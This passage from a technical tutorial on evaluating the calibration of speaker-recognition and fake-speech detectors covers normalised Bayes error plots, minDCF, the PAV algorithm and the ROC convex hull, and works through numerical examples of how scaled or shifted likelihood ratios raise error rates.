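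### Reading one point at an effective prior of 0.001

At the operating point that NIST introduced in 2010, p is 0.001 and exp(−x) is 999, so the formula becomes:

y = Pmiss + 999 × Pfa

Suppose system A has a miss rate of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 at the threshold of 6.9. Its y is 0.20 + 0.0999, or about 0.30. System B has a miss rate of 0.12 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, so its y is 0.12 + 0.999, or about 1.12. At this threshold, B's users would do better without it, even though it finds more of the targets than A and raises only one false alarm per thousand non-target trials.

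Among a million trials at this prior, 1,000 are targets and 999,000 are non-targets. A misses 200 targets and raises about 100 false alarms, for a total of about 300 errors. B misses 120 targets and raises 999 false alarms, for a total of 1,119. Rejecting every trial would produce 1,000 errors, all misses. With its miss rate of 12%, B would need a false-alarm rate below 0.088% to produce fewer errors than rejecting every trial does.

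The figures for B also prove that its LLRs are wrong, if the test set is large enough to trust the two rates. B accepts 88% of targets and 0.1% of non-targets, so acceptance by B is 880 times as probable for a target as for a non-target. But B accepts a trial only if it has given that trial a likelihood ratio of at least 999. If those ratios were correct, the accepted trials as a group would also have a ratio of at least 999. The same reasoning works at every negative x, because y exceeds 1 exactly when

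(1 − Pmiss) / Pfa < exp(−x)

which means that the accepted trials, taken together, carry weaker evidence than the weakest ratio assigned to any of them. At positive x it is the rejected trials that give the fault away, since together they favour the target class more than any of their own ratios allows. A's accepted trials have a ratio of 8,000, which is compatible with good calibration but does not establish it.

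The BOSARIS Toolkit can draw the two terms of y as separate curves. In the 2010 plots, the misses are blue, the normalised false alarms are green, and a dashed vertical line marks x = −6.91. The vertical axis, labelled "normalized DCF", is y, and the horizontal axis, labelled "logit Ptar", is x. For B, the separate curves would show that false alarms contribute 1.00 of the 1.12.

### Finding all the error rates in one sort

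A curve needs hundreds of operating points to look smooth, and each point has its own threshold. The simplest program goes through the whole trial list once per threshold. ABC's development list for 2010 had about eight million trials, so a curve with 1,000 points would require eight billion comparisons. Brümmer and de Villiers report that traditional implementations could take several minutes for a few million scores.

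Their faster method puts the thresholds into the same list as the LLRs and sorts everything together. The number of target trials that precede a threshold in the sorted list is then the number of misses at that threshold. The non-targets that precede it are the correct rejections, and the remaining non-targets are false alarms. A single walk through the list collects all the counts:

```
input: T target LLRs, N non-target LLRs, operating points x[1] ... x[D]

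list = every target LLR, labelled "target"
     + every non-target LLR, labelled "non-target"
     + every value -x[i], labelled "threshold i"

sort list from lowest to highest
    (on a tie, put the threshold before the LLR)

misses = 0
correct_rejections = 0

for each item in list:
    if item is a target:
        misses = misses + 1
    else if item is a non-target:
        correct_rejections = correct_rejections + 1
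    else if item is threshold i:
        Pmiss = misses / T
        Pfa   = (N - correct_rejections) / N
        p     = 1 / (1 + exp(-x[i]))
        y[i]  = (p * Pmiss + (1 - p) * Pfa) / min(p, 1 - p)
```

The rule for ties is there because an LLR equal to the threshold leads to acceptance.

A toy case with three targets and four non-targets shows the method at work. The targets have LLRs of −1, 3 and 8, the non-targets have −6, −2, 0.5 and 4, and the thresholds are 2.3 and 6.9. The sorted list is:

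−6, −2, −1, 0.5, **2.3**, 3, 4, **6.9**, 8

One target and three non-targets score below the threshold of 2.3, so the miss rate there is 1/3, the false-alarm rate is 1/4, and y is about 2.8. Two targets and all four non-targets score below 6.9, so the miss rate there is 2/3, the false-alarm rate is 0, and y is about 0.67.

Brümmer and de Villiers compute the same counts from positions instead of running totals. They delete the non-targets from the sorted list, look up the position of each threshold, and subtract the number of thresholds up to and including that one. The result is the number of misses. Deleting the targets instead gives the number of correct rejections. For the i-th of D thresholds they subtract D − i + 1, which is right only if the operating points run from the lowest prior to the highest, so that the first one has the highest threshold. If the operating points run the other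 way, the number to subtract is i.

Sorting takes most of the running time. It needs about M × log M steps, where M is the number of trials plus the number of thresholds, and the walk through the sorted list then takes M steps. For eight million trials and 1,000 thresholds, that is roughly 180 million comparisons instead of eight billion. Adding operating points barely increases the running time, because even 10,000 thresholds add little to the length of the list. Brümmer and de Villiers report a running time of a few seconds for a few million scores. The minimum curve, which shows the error rate at the best threshold for each operating point, requires a different algorithm.

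### Software

The BOSARIS Toolkit is written in MATLAB. Its core is the code that Brümmer and de Villiers wrote for ABC's 2010 entry. LIUM, a computer science laboratory in Le Mans, dates the toolkit to a workshop in Brno from 5 July to 6 August of that year. The toolkit has a binary format for score files because text files had become unworkable with eight million trials. One of ABC's files was about 60 times larger as text, and the binary version loaded about 160 times faster.

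LIUM translated part of BOSARIS into Python for its own package, SIDEKIT. The Python code that accompanies the tutorial is called PYLLR, and an authorised offshoot, LLR-Evaluation, can be installed with pip as llreval. Most of its algorithms are translated from BOSARIS, and its examples include code that redraws the tutorial's plots.

Forensic scientists have their own implementation in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *LIR Python Likelihood Ratio Toolkit*, which first came out in 2020 and was redesigned from scratch in 2025. Its *lir.algorithms.bayeserror* module draws the plot with the base-10 logarithm of the threshold on the horizontal axis. Converting from x involves changing the sign and dividing by 2.3, which moves NIST's 2010 operating point from −6.9 on the left to +3 on the right. The documentation also reproduces older MATLAB code that plots −log10(y), which flips the plot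 vertically so that the default system is at zero and useful systems lie above it.

By default the module also adds one misleading likelihood ratio to each class before it counts errors. This makes the plot deliberately pessimistic for small test sets. With 499 real non-target trials and a threshold of 1,000, the added false alarm contributes 1,000 × 1/500 = 2 to y, so even a system with no real false alarms would appear worse than the default system at that threshold. Someone comparing the result with a BOSARIS plot should set this option to zero first.

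## The minimum curve and the gap above it

System A has a normalised error rate of 0.30 at an effective prior of 0.001, which is clearly better than the default system. Its LLRs may still be badly calibrated, because another threshold on the same LLRs might have lowered this rate to 0.2. The evaluator can check by using the true labels to find the threshold with the lowest error rate. Repeating this at every operating point and dividing each minimum error rate by the default system's error rate at that point gives the minimum curve.

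### The best threshold at each operating point

At an effective prior p, the minimum error rate is the smallest value of

p × Pmiss(γ) + (1 − p) × Pfa(γ)

over all thresholds γ. The actual curve uses the same expression with γ fixed at −x. Only a limited number of thresholds need checking, since moving one between two neighbouring scores changes no decision. Ten different scores allow eleven cuts: one below all the scores, one above them, and nine in between. NIST has long calculated this minimum at a single operating point under the name minDCF, and Brümmer remarks that speaker recognition papers often quote it without the actual DCF.

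The minimum curve never rises above 1, because the available thresholds include one that accepts every trial and one that rejects every trial, and the better of those two is the default system. The actual curve cannot lie below the minimum curve on the same trials, because the Bayes threshold is also one of the available thresholds. This second limit holds only if one threshold applies to all trials, so a participant who made hard decisions with separate thresholds for men and women could, in principle, beat the minDCF of the pooled scores.

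The minimum curve can reach 1 even for a perfectly calibrated system. Brümmer and de Villiers simulated target scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and non-target scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every score is at least about a ninth as probable for a target as for a non-target, so the correct LLR never falls below about −2.2. When x is above 2.2, the right decision is to accept whatever the score, so using the scores can't lower the error rate and the curve equals 1.

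### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which dates from 1955, finds a single recalibration that reaches the minimum at every operating point, even though the best cut may differ from one point to another. It assigns an LLR to every labelled trial, subject only to the constraint that a higher score never gets a lower LLR.

Take ten trials, four of them targets, whose scores a system presents as LLRs:

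| Score | Class | Starting value | Pooled proportion | Likelihood ratio | New LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | non-target | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| −3 | non-target | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| −2.5 | target | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| −1 | non-target | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | non-target | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | non-target | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | target | 1 | 2/3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2.6 | target | 1 | 2/3 | 3 | 1.10 |
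| 4 | non-target | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 6 | target | 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

Each target starts with the value 1 and each non-target with 0. The lowest-scoring violation is the target at −2.5, whose 1 comes before the 0 at −1. The algorithm pools the two trials and gives both the proportion of targets in the pool, 1/2. The next trial has a 0, so it joins the pool and lowers the proportion to 1/3, and the trial at 0.8 then lowers it to 1/4. Further up, the non-target at 4 pools with the target at 2.6, which gives 1/2. That is lower than the 1 at 1.5, so that trial joins the pool too, which raises the proportion to 2/3 and leaves no violations.

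These proportions still reflect the mix of the test set. To remove it, take the log odds of the proportion q and subtract the log of the ratio of targets to non-targets in the whole set:

LLR = log(q / (1 − q)) − log(T / N)

The odds in the upper pool are 2, and dividing by 4/6 gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting gives the same answer, because the pool contains half of the targets and a sixth of the non-targets, and 1/2 divided by 1/6 is 3.

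The next table compares decisions based on the original scores with those based on the new LLRs. It lists errors as misses, then false alarms.

| x | Bayes threshold | Errors, original scores | Actual y | Errors, new LLRs | Minimum y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 4.6 | 3 and 0 | 0.75 | 3 and 0 | 0.75 |
| −2.3 | 2.3 | 2 and 1 | 2.16 | 3 and 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 1 and 1 | 0.42 |
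| 2.3 | −2.3 | 1 and 4 | 3.16 | 0 and 4 | 0.67 |

Trying all eleven cuts at each operating point gives the same minima as the last column. The original scores happen to reach the minimum at x = −4.6, but they do worse than the default system at −2.3 and 2.3.

Tied scores should receive equal LLRs. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026), a forensic paper, uses a version of PAV that enforces this. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give an example with twelve observations but only seven distinct scores, which PAV reduces to four pools with proportions 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

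### The convex hull of the ROC curve

The same result has a geometric form. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the error rates at every possible threshold. Speaker recognition puts the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical axis. Most other fields plot the hit rate instead of the miss rate, which flips the curve vertically. With a finite test set, the curve is a staircase with one step for each trial.

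The lower-left edge of the convex hull follows the path of a string pulled tight beneath the staircase. For the ten trials, its corners, written as false-alarm rate and miss rate, are (1, 0), (2/3, 0), (1/6, 1/4), (0, 3/4) and (0, 1). The first segment is flat, so its steepness is 0. Between the second and third corners the miss rate rises by 1/4 while the false-alarm rate falls by 1/2, so the steepness is 1/2. Between the third and fourth it is 3, and the last segment is vertical, so its steepness is infinite. These four values are the likelihood ratios that PAV produced.

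Each segment of the convex hull spans one PAV pool. Its height is the share of all targets in the pool, and its width is the share of all non-targets. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, showed that PAV and the convex hull method are equivalent. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) states this as a theorem: after isotonic regression, the problem that PAV solves, the ROC curve is the convex hull of the original one.

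The hull also explains why thresholding the new LLRs reaches every minimum. At a given effective prior p, all pairs of error rates with the same total error rate lie on a straight line of steepness (1 − p) / p, which is the Bayes threshold written as a likelihood ratio. Lines closer to the origin have lower total error rates. The minimum therefore lies on the closest line that touches the staircase, and that line touches it at a corner of the hull. With a threshold of 2, the corner is (1/6, 1/4). When the threshold rises above 3, the line becomes steeper than the hull segment above that corner, and the minimum moves to (0, 3/4). The three trials with a new likelihood ratio of 3 change from accepted to rejected at the same point.

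Points between two corners correspond to choosing at random between two cuts. Brümmer proves that including them never lowers the minimum, since the average of two error rates cannot be below the smaller one. The BOSARIS Toolkit therefore runs PAV once to find the corners and compares only those at each operating point. Because there are usually very few corners, the minimum curve is about as quick to compute as the actual one.

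Replacing the staircase with its hull removes any dents. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) attributes dents to chance and low counts, on the assumption that observers do no worse than guessing. But dents can also be real. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a curve has no dents exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and two Gaussians with unequal spreads break this condition. In the simulation by Brümmer and de Villiers, raw scores below about −3.4 are evidence for a target, because the target distribution is wider. PAV cannot use this evidence when applied to the raw scores. The loss is negligible in that simulation, since only about seven targets in 10,000 score so low, but strictly speaking the minimum curve is the best result among recalibrations that keep the order of the scores.

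### Why one solution serves every scoring rule

A proper scoring rule penalises stated probabilities so that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Examples include the Brier score, the logarithmic score behind Cllr, and the penalty for accepting or rejecting at a fixed threshold. The best recalibration usually depends on the rule. If the evaluator may only rescale and shift the scores, the best scale and shift depend on both the rule and the prior.

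Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that the PAV solution is optimal for all of these rules at once. The central fact is that when a group of trials must share one value, and a proportion r of them are targets, their total loss under any proper scoring rule never increases as that value moves towards r from either side.

The target at 1.5 and the pair above it have proportions of 1 and 1/2, so the ordering constraint prevents the evaluator from giving each group its own proportion. From any permitted pair of values, the evaluator can raise the lower group's value towards 1, or reduce the upper group's towards 1/2, without increasing the cost, until the two values meet. An optimal solution therefore gives both groups the same value, and the best shared value is their joint proportion, 2/3. The same argument justifies every other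 pooling step, whichever rule sets the costs.

Earlier proofs covered the logarithmic score, the Brier score and other costs that are convex functions of the stated probability. The cost of an accept-or-reject decision jumps at the threshold, so it is not convex, and the error rates in this plot required the more general proof.

The prior does not affect the result either. Giving targets more weight multiplies the odds in every pool by the same factor, so the same adjacent pools are out of order. Subtracting the prior log odds from each pool's log odds then removes that factor.

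### The equal error rate as an upper bound

The equal error rate is usually quoted as a property of one threshold, but it also limits the error rate at every prior. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors*, derive this for a perfectly calibrated system. With equal costs, and with the Bayes threshold written as a likelihood ratio t = (1 − p) / p, the error rate is

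E(p) = p × Pmiss(t) + (1 − p) × Pfa(t)

Raising the prior slightly has two effects. It shifts weight from false alarms to misses, which changes E at the rate Pmiss − Pfa. It also lowers t, so trials with a ratio right at the threshold switch from rejected to accepted. If f and g are the densities of the ratio for targets and non-targets, the second effect is proportional to p × f(t) − (1 − p) × g(t). Calibration means that f(t) = t × g(t), and putting in the value of t makes the difference zero. What remains is

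dE/dp = Pmiss(t) − Pfa(t)

When the prior is low, the threshold is high and misses are more frequent than false alarms, so E rises with p. The miss rate then falls and the false-alarm rate grows until they are equal, and from there on E declines. At the peak, E is p × EER + (1 − p) × EER, where EER is the equal error rate, and this is simply EER. A calibrated system also does at least as well as the default system, so:

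E(p) ≤ min(p, 1 − p, EER)

Brümmer and colleagues call this the trapezium bound, after its shape when plotted against p. The sloping sides show how easy the problem is from the prior alone, without the recordings, and the flat top shows the quality of the verifier. For the Gaussian system with an equal error rate of 6.7%, the bound at a prior of 0.5 is 6.7%, which is also the system's actual error rate. At a prior of 0.01, the bound is 1% and the actual rate is about 0.6%. The bound is looser between these priors. At 0.092, it is still 6.7%, but the actual rate is 3.2%.

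The minimum curve of a real test set has the same property before normalisation. For any fixed cut, the error rate is a straight line in p, running from the false-alarm rate at p = 0 to the miss rate at p = 1. The unnormalised minimum follows the lowest line at each p, so it bends only downwards and has a single highest level. In the ten-trial example, the curve peaks at p = 2/3, where the lines for the second and third corners of the hull cross at a height of 2/9 (22%). This is also the value of both error rates at the point on the hull where they are equal.

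No cut in that example has equal error rates. The best one misses 25% of the targets and accepts 17% of the non-targets. Brümmer and de Villiers therefore propose reading the equal error rate off the hull, which replaces an arbitrary interpolation with one that matches the minimum curve. They also recommend that developers aim to lower the equal error rate, because lowering the peak tends to lower the whole curve. However, the peak can move sideways, and error rates far from it can then rise.

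In Brümmer's experiments, the unnormalised minimum curve always peaked near a prior of 0.5, where the default system makes the most errors. After normalisation, which divides by the default error rate, this region is usually the lowest part of the curve, at roughly twice the equal error rate.

Poor calibration can push the actual error rate above the trapezium bound. Brümmer and colleagues tested a conventional verifier on three data sets. On two of them, its actual error rate somewhat exceeded the equal error rate at some priors but stayed below the default system's error rate. On the third, which consisted of very clean speech, the equal error rate was only about 0.1%, but the actual error rate far exceeded both limits. A developer who looked only at the equal error rate would have judged this the verifier's best result.

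### What the gap measures

The distance between the actual and minimum curves at any operating point is the calibration loss there. The normalised plot shows this loss as a fraction of the default system's error rate. In the ten-trial example at x = 0, the actual value is 0.75, of which 0.33 is calibration loss and 0.42 is error that no order-preserving recalibration could remove.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the system, because the evaluator uses the true labels of the evaluation trials to compute the minimum. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) makes this explicit for data from NIST's 2012 evaluation, where the PAV reference used those labels but the calibration methods under test were trained on separate development data. PAV trained on the development data would no longer have been optimal on the evaluation data either.

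With few errors, this advantage can be large. Suppose a test has one target and one non-target, and the scores are random. The target scores higher half the time, and the minimum curve is then zero everywhere, even though the system is worthless. A less extreme case is the Gaussian system tested on 200 non-targets and plenty of targets, at an effective prior of 0.001. A single false alarm would add about 5 to y, so the best threshold is just above the highest non-target, typically at an LLR of about 3.6. The minimum is then about 0.38. The actual curve is usually at 0.79, because the Bayes threshold of 6.9 causes more misses. The plot therefore shows a gap of about 0.4 even though the system is perfectly calibrated.

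The simulation by Brümmer and de Villiers shows the same effect. The curve for the correct LLRs nearly matches the minimum curve wherever there are at least 30 errors of each type. Where false alarms are scarcer, the correct LLRs do worse than one of the deliberately distorted versions, so a wide gap there is weak evidence of a calibration fault. A narrow gap where errors are plentiful is good evidence that decisions at that operating point lose little through poor calibration.

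### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Users can avoid calibration by fixing a false-alarm rate, as described earlier. This takes only non-target recordings, which are often easier to collect than target recordings, and users don't have to specify a prior or a cost. If target recordings are also available, the miss rate at the chosen threshold measures accuracy.

Besides the objection that the rate may not hold on new recordings, Brümmer and colleagues argue that the threshold cannot adapt to a new application and that the method generally minimises neither errors nor costs. They add that the method is poorly suited to testing on independent data, because both error rates could change there. This last point seems overstated, because an evaluator can apply the fixed threshold to new trials and report both rates. Comparing two systems is awkward, though, when both rates differ.

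A stronger argument is that the same false-alarm rate implies a different trade-off between misses and false alarms for different systems. For the Gaussian system with σ = 3, a rate of 1% puts the threshold at an LLR of about 2.5, which suits an effective prior of 8%. For the better system with σ = 4, the threshold is about 1.3, which suits an effective prior of 21%. A user who upgrades and keeps the 1% rule therefore changes the trade-off without deciding to. The rule can also be a poor fit for the application. At NIST's 2010 operating point, a false-alarm rate of 1% alone contributes about ten times the total error rate of rejecting every trial.

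Still, the requirement is sometimes a false-alarm rate. An investigator who has time to check 100 false leads in an archive of 10,000 recordings needs a false-alarm rate of about 1%, whatever the prior, as long as recordings of the wanted person are rare. If no target recordings exist, the evaluator cannot count misses or run PAV, and a limit on false alarms may be all that they can set from data.

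A user who has target recordings but no prior can set the threshold at the equal error rate, which minimises the worst-case error rate over all priors. For the Gaussian system with σ = 3, this gives an error rate of 6.7% at every prior. Under the 1% rule, the error rate ranges from 1% if every trial is a non-target to 25% if every trial is a target. However, the equal-error-rate threshold limits only the number of errors, and when targets are rare, rejecting every trial gives an error rate much lower than 6.7%.

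A user can also limit false alarms with calibrated LLRs. By the same bound that gave 0.1% at a ratio of 999, a threshold of 4.6 (a ratio of 100) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% for any calibrated system. This threshold is stricter than the Gaussian system needs. It gives a false-alarm rate of only 0.12% and misses 51% of targets, compared with 25% when the user sets the false-alarm rate to exactly 1%.

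## How different calibration faults appear on the plot

A gap between the actual and minimum curves means that the LLRs are wrong at some operating point. How the gap changes along the horizontal axis helps to identify the error, because LLRs that are too extreme, not extreme enough or off by a constant produce differently shaped curves. The shapes are easiest to learn by distorting the LLRs of a well-calibrated system.

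### Scaling and shifting a calibrated system

Take the calibrated Gaussian system with μ = 4.5 and σ = 3, at x = −4.6. The Bayes threshold is 4.6. Now suppose that a mistake in the software doubles every LLR. The user still accepts when the output reaches 4.6, but a doubled output of 4.6 corresponds to a correct LLR of only 2.3. The user therefore gets the error rates of the calibrated system at a threshold of 2.3:

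Pmiss = Φ((2.3 − 4.5) / 3) = 0.232

Pfa = Φ(−(2.3 + 4.5) / 3) = 0.0117

On this side of the plot the false-alarm rate has a weight of exp(4.6), or about 99.5, so y = 0.232 + 1.164, or about 1.40. The same method works for other calibration faults. A fault that adds 2 to every LLR lowers the correct LLR needed for acceptance from 4.6 to 2.6, and one that halves every LLR raises it to 9.2.

| Output at x = −4.6 | Correct LLR needed to accept | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | 99.5 × false-alarm rate | y |
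|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4.6 | 51.3% | 0.121% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Doubled | 2.3 | 23.2% | 1.17% | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Plus 2 | 2.6 | 26.3% | 0.90% | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| Halved | 9.2 | 94.1% | 0.00025% | 0.0002 | 0.94 |

All four systems rank the trials in the same order, so they have the same equal error rate, 6.7%, and the same minimum curve, which is at 0.63 here. The calibration loss is 0.76 for the doubled LLRs, 0.52 for the shifted ones and 0.31 for the halved ones.

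Repeating the calculation at other operating points gives the curves:

| x | Calibrated | Doubled | Plus 2 | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.9 | 0.86 | 4.36 | 1.41 | 0.999 |
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| −2.3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 4.6 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 6.9 | 0.86 | 4.36 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

The curves for the doubled and halved LLRs both touch the minimum curve at x = 0. The doubled curve moves away from it slowly, crosses the default line y = 1 near x = −4 and x = 4, and then climbs steeply, reaching about 17 at x = −10. The halved curve flattens out just below the default line. Near the centre, halving increases the error rate more than doubling does, so an evaluator who stopped at x = −2.3 would wrongly conclude that halving is the worse fault for any application with rare targets.

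The shifted LLRs give a lopsided curve that stays above the minimum even at x = 0. It crosses y = 1 only on the left, near −3.9, peaks at about 1.41 around x = −7, and then falls back towards 1. Subtracting 2 instead of adding it would produce the mirror image.

At x = 0 the Bayes threshold is zero. Doubling or halving an LLR does not change its sign, so every decision stays the same. A test with equal priors and equal costs therefore cannot detect a scale fault of any size.

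An offset can move this blind spot to another operating point. Suppose a system outputs 2L, where L is the correct LLR, and its developer subtracts 4.6 to get good results at x = −4.6. The output 2L − 4.6 reaches 4.6 exactly when L does, so the curve touches the minimum there and the system looks perfectly calibrated. But at x = 4.6 the system accepts only if L is at least zero. It then misses 6.7% of the targets, each miss has a weight of 99.5, and y is about 6.7. If a curve touches the minimum at the operating point the system was tuned for and rises above the minimum on both sides, the scale is probably wrong.

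### Why understating evidence is safer than overstating it

In these examples, halving the LLRs never takes the curve above the default line, but doubling them does. The result for halving holds for every calibrated system. Let L be a calibrated LLR and suppose the system outputs aL, where 0 < a ≤ 1.

When x is negative, the threshold −x is positive, and the system accepts a trial only if aL ≥ −x. Because multiplying by a shrinks L, L must also be at least −x, so every accepted trial has a correct likelihood ratio of at least exp(−x). The accepted trials as a group therefore have at least that ratio too. Since y can exceed 1 only if the group's ratio is lower, as it was for system B, y cannot exceed 1 here.

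When x is positive, the system rejects a trial only if aL < −x, in which case L is also below −x. The rejected trials therefore have correct likelihood ratios below exp(−x), so Pmiss ≤ exp(−x) × (1 − Pfa). Multiplying by exp(x) and rearranging gives y = exp(x) × Pmiss + Pfa ≤ 1. At x = 0 the system makes the same decisions as the calibrated system, which never does worse than the default.

The factor a may differ from one LLR to the next, because the argument requires only that each LLR moves towards zero without crossing it. The argument assumes exact probabilities, so a shrunken system's curve can rise slightly above 1 by chance on a finite test set.

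Good's loaded die illustrates the effect of overstatement. A six has a correct ratio of 2 in favour of loading. Doubling its LLR squares the ratio to 4, so a user whose threshold is a ratio of 3 will accept the loading hypothesis whenever a six comes up. That user misses two thirds of the loaded dice and raises a false alarm on a sixth of the fair ones, so y = 2/3 + 3 × 1/6, or about 1.17. With the correct ratio, the user would always reject the loading hypothesis, and y would be 1.

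For the same reason, adding 2 does serious harm only on the left of the plot. The shift overstates evidence for a target and understates evidence against one, and only the overstated evidence can push the curve above the default line.

The guarantee is only a weak reason for a developer who expects trouble on new data to shrink LLRs deliberately, because the default system is a low standard. At x = −4.6, the calibrated Gaussian system makes 37% fewer errors than the default system, while the version with halved LLRs makes only 6% fewer.

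Real faults often affect only part of the LLR range. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) examines a system that compares glass fragments. In its worst case, the LLRs were well calibrated in the middle of the range and wrong at both ends. On a related plot of cross-entropy instead of error rate, the system did worse than one that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1, but only at very low prior odds. The paper traces this to the large LLRs. At moderate prior odds these are already far above the decision threshold, so exaggerating them changes no decision.

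### A synthetic system and two real ones

The Gaussian example has symmetric distributions, but real scores rarely do. Brümmer and de Villiers drew a plot for simulated scores, with targets of mean 3 and standard deviation 2 and non-targets of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They compared the correct LLRs with versions they had deliberately shifted or scaled. The altered versions had higher error rates almost everywhere. The version with halved LLRs never did worse than the default system, as follows from the proof, but all the others did in places.

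With these distributions, doubling the LLRs can also raise the error rate at operating points where the correct LLRs do no better than the prior alone. To the right of x = 2.2 the correct system accepts every trial, because its LLRs never fall below about −2.2. Doubling extends their range down to −4.4. At x = 3 the threshold is −3, so the doubled system rejects every trial whose correct LLR is below −1.5. It misses about 9% of the targets, each with a weight of 20, and y comes to about 2.2. On the left, at x = −4.6, y is about 1.08 for the doubled system and 0.61 for the correct one.

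Brümmer and de Villiers plotted a well-calibrated and a badly calibrated speaker detector from NIST's 2010 evaluation. Each plot covers the region left of zero and, for comparison, includes results on the 2008 recordings used for calibration.

The plots show the misses and the weighted false alarms as separate curves. The miss curve cannot rise above 1, but the false-alarm curve has no upper limit because its weight grows tenfold for every 2.3 units to the left. If the false-alarm rate falls by less than a factor of ten over that distance, the curve rises. Brümmer and de Villiers attribute the shape of the curves in badly calibrated regions to this exponential weighting.

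The separate curves for misses and false alarms are useful when different faults could produce the same total. The halved Gaussian system has a y of 0.94 at x = −4.6, almost all of it from misses. Another system could reach the same total with 0.25 from misses and 0.69 from false alarms. The threshold would be too lenient for that system's LLRs, which would need to be lowered, whereas the halved LLRs need to be raised.

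### Good discrimination on unfamiliar recordings

A system can acquire a shift or a scale fault without any change to its software. The conventional verifier in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* summarised each recording with a neural network, then used probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical model of how speakers and recordings vary, to compare the summaries. A fixed scale and offset turned the resulting scores into LLRs. The verifier failed on very clean speech, although its equal error rate there was only about 0.1%. Brümmer and colleagues blame dataset shift, a difference between the test recordings and those used to develop the system.

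An invented example shows how such a failure can happen. By the relations that van Leeuwen and Brümmer derived, a calibrated Gaussian system with an equal error rate of 0.1% has a μ of about 19 and a σ of about 6.2. Suppose that clean speech makes all recordings look more alike to the system and raises every output by 10. The ranking of the trials and the equal error rate stay the same. But at x = 0 the system now accepts about 7% of the non-targets, which gives an overall error rate of 3.5%, 35 times the equal error rate. At x = −4.6, y is about 1.3. These errors occur because the threshold is now in the wrong place between the two classes, even though the classes are still very well separated.

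The tutorial also tested a more complex verifier, DCA-PLDA, whose developers trained it directly to tell target from non-target trials and used more varied speech. DCA-PLDA was much better calibrated on all three data sets. The two verifiers differ in both method and training data, so the comparison cannot show which accounts for the better calibration.

At the far right of the plot, even DCA-PLDA did worse than the prior alone. Brümmer and colleagues had preliminary evidence that the cause was labelling errors in the test part of VoxCeleb 2, a large public collection of speech. Such errors matter a great deal there because the weight of a miss grows as exp(x). If one target trial in 1,000 contains two different speakers, a good verifier will give that trial a strongly negative LLR, and the evaluator will count a miss. These misses alone add 0.001 × exp(x) to y, which is about 1 at x = 6.9.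 Non-target trials that contain only one speaker have the same effect at the far left. In a test with 10,000 target trials, only about ten would be mislabelled, so someone could listen to them before blaming the verifier.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found a similar problem in a detector of synthetic speech. Its equal error rate was 0.21% on recordings from the benchmark used to train it. At the same threshold, on a different collection of real and fake speech called In-the-Wild, the detector accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine recordings. Its equal error rate on the new collection was 11.2%, which looks tolerable by comparison.

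These results correspond to a single point on the normalised plot. If genuine speech is the target class and the fixed threshold is the zero of the LLR scale, the value of y at x = 0 is the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.79. With the best threshold for the new recordings, this sum would be at most 0.22, twice the equal error rate, so most of the loss comes from calibration. On part of another benchmark, ASVspoof 2021 DF, the sum was 0.34 and would have been at most 0.16 with the best threshold.

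Zhou and Wang also tried to repair the detector without labels from the new recordings. One method treats the top quarter of the scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, and fits a new scale and offset to them. On In-the-Wild, it reduced the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. In the ASVspoof 2021 DF data, however, 96% of the recordings were fakes, so both quarters were mostly fakes. The repaired detector accepted every recording, which puts it exactly on the default line. Another method rescales the new scores to a standard mean and spread. On In-the-Wild, it raised the share of genuine speech rejected to 89.9%.

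Labelled data help only as far as they resemble the recordings to come. The developers of *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, fitted a calibration on the development set of the ASVspoof 5 benchmark and measured the actual cost before and after:

| Detector | Development set, before | After | Evaluation set, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.741 | 0.283 | 0.887 | 0.723 |
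| SSL-MHFA | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

On the data used to fit it, calibration cut the cost by about 60% for both detectors. On the evaluation set, it cut the cost by 46% for SSL-MHFA and by only 18% for ResNet18. We would need the minimum costs to tell how much of the remaining cost is due to miscalibration, since the detectors may also separate the classes less well on the evaluation set. The paper warns that overfitting and mismatched data often destroy calibration in practice.

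### Faults that pooling hides

A test set usually mixes several recording conditions, and the plot combines their errors. Faults in different conditions can then cancel. Suppose a verifier can output only two likelihood ratios, 10 and 0.82. Half of the targets and half of the non-targets come from a quiet room, and the rest come from a moving car.

| Condition | Targets with output 10 | Non-targets with output 10 | Correct ratio for output 10 | y at a threshold ratio of 5 |
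|---|---|---|---|---|
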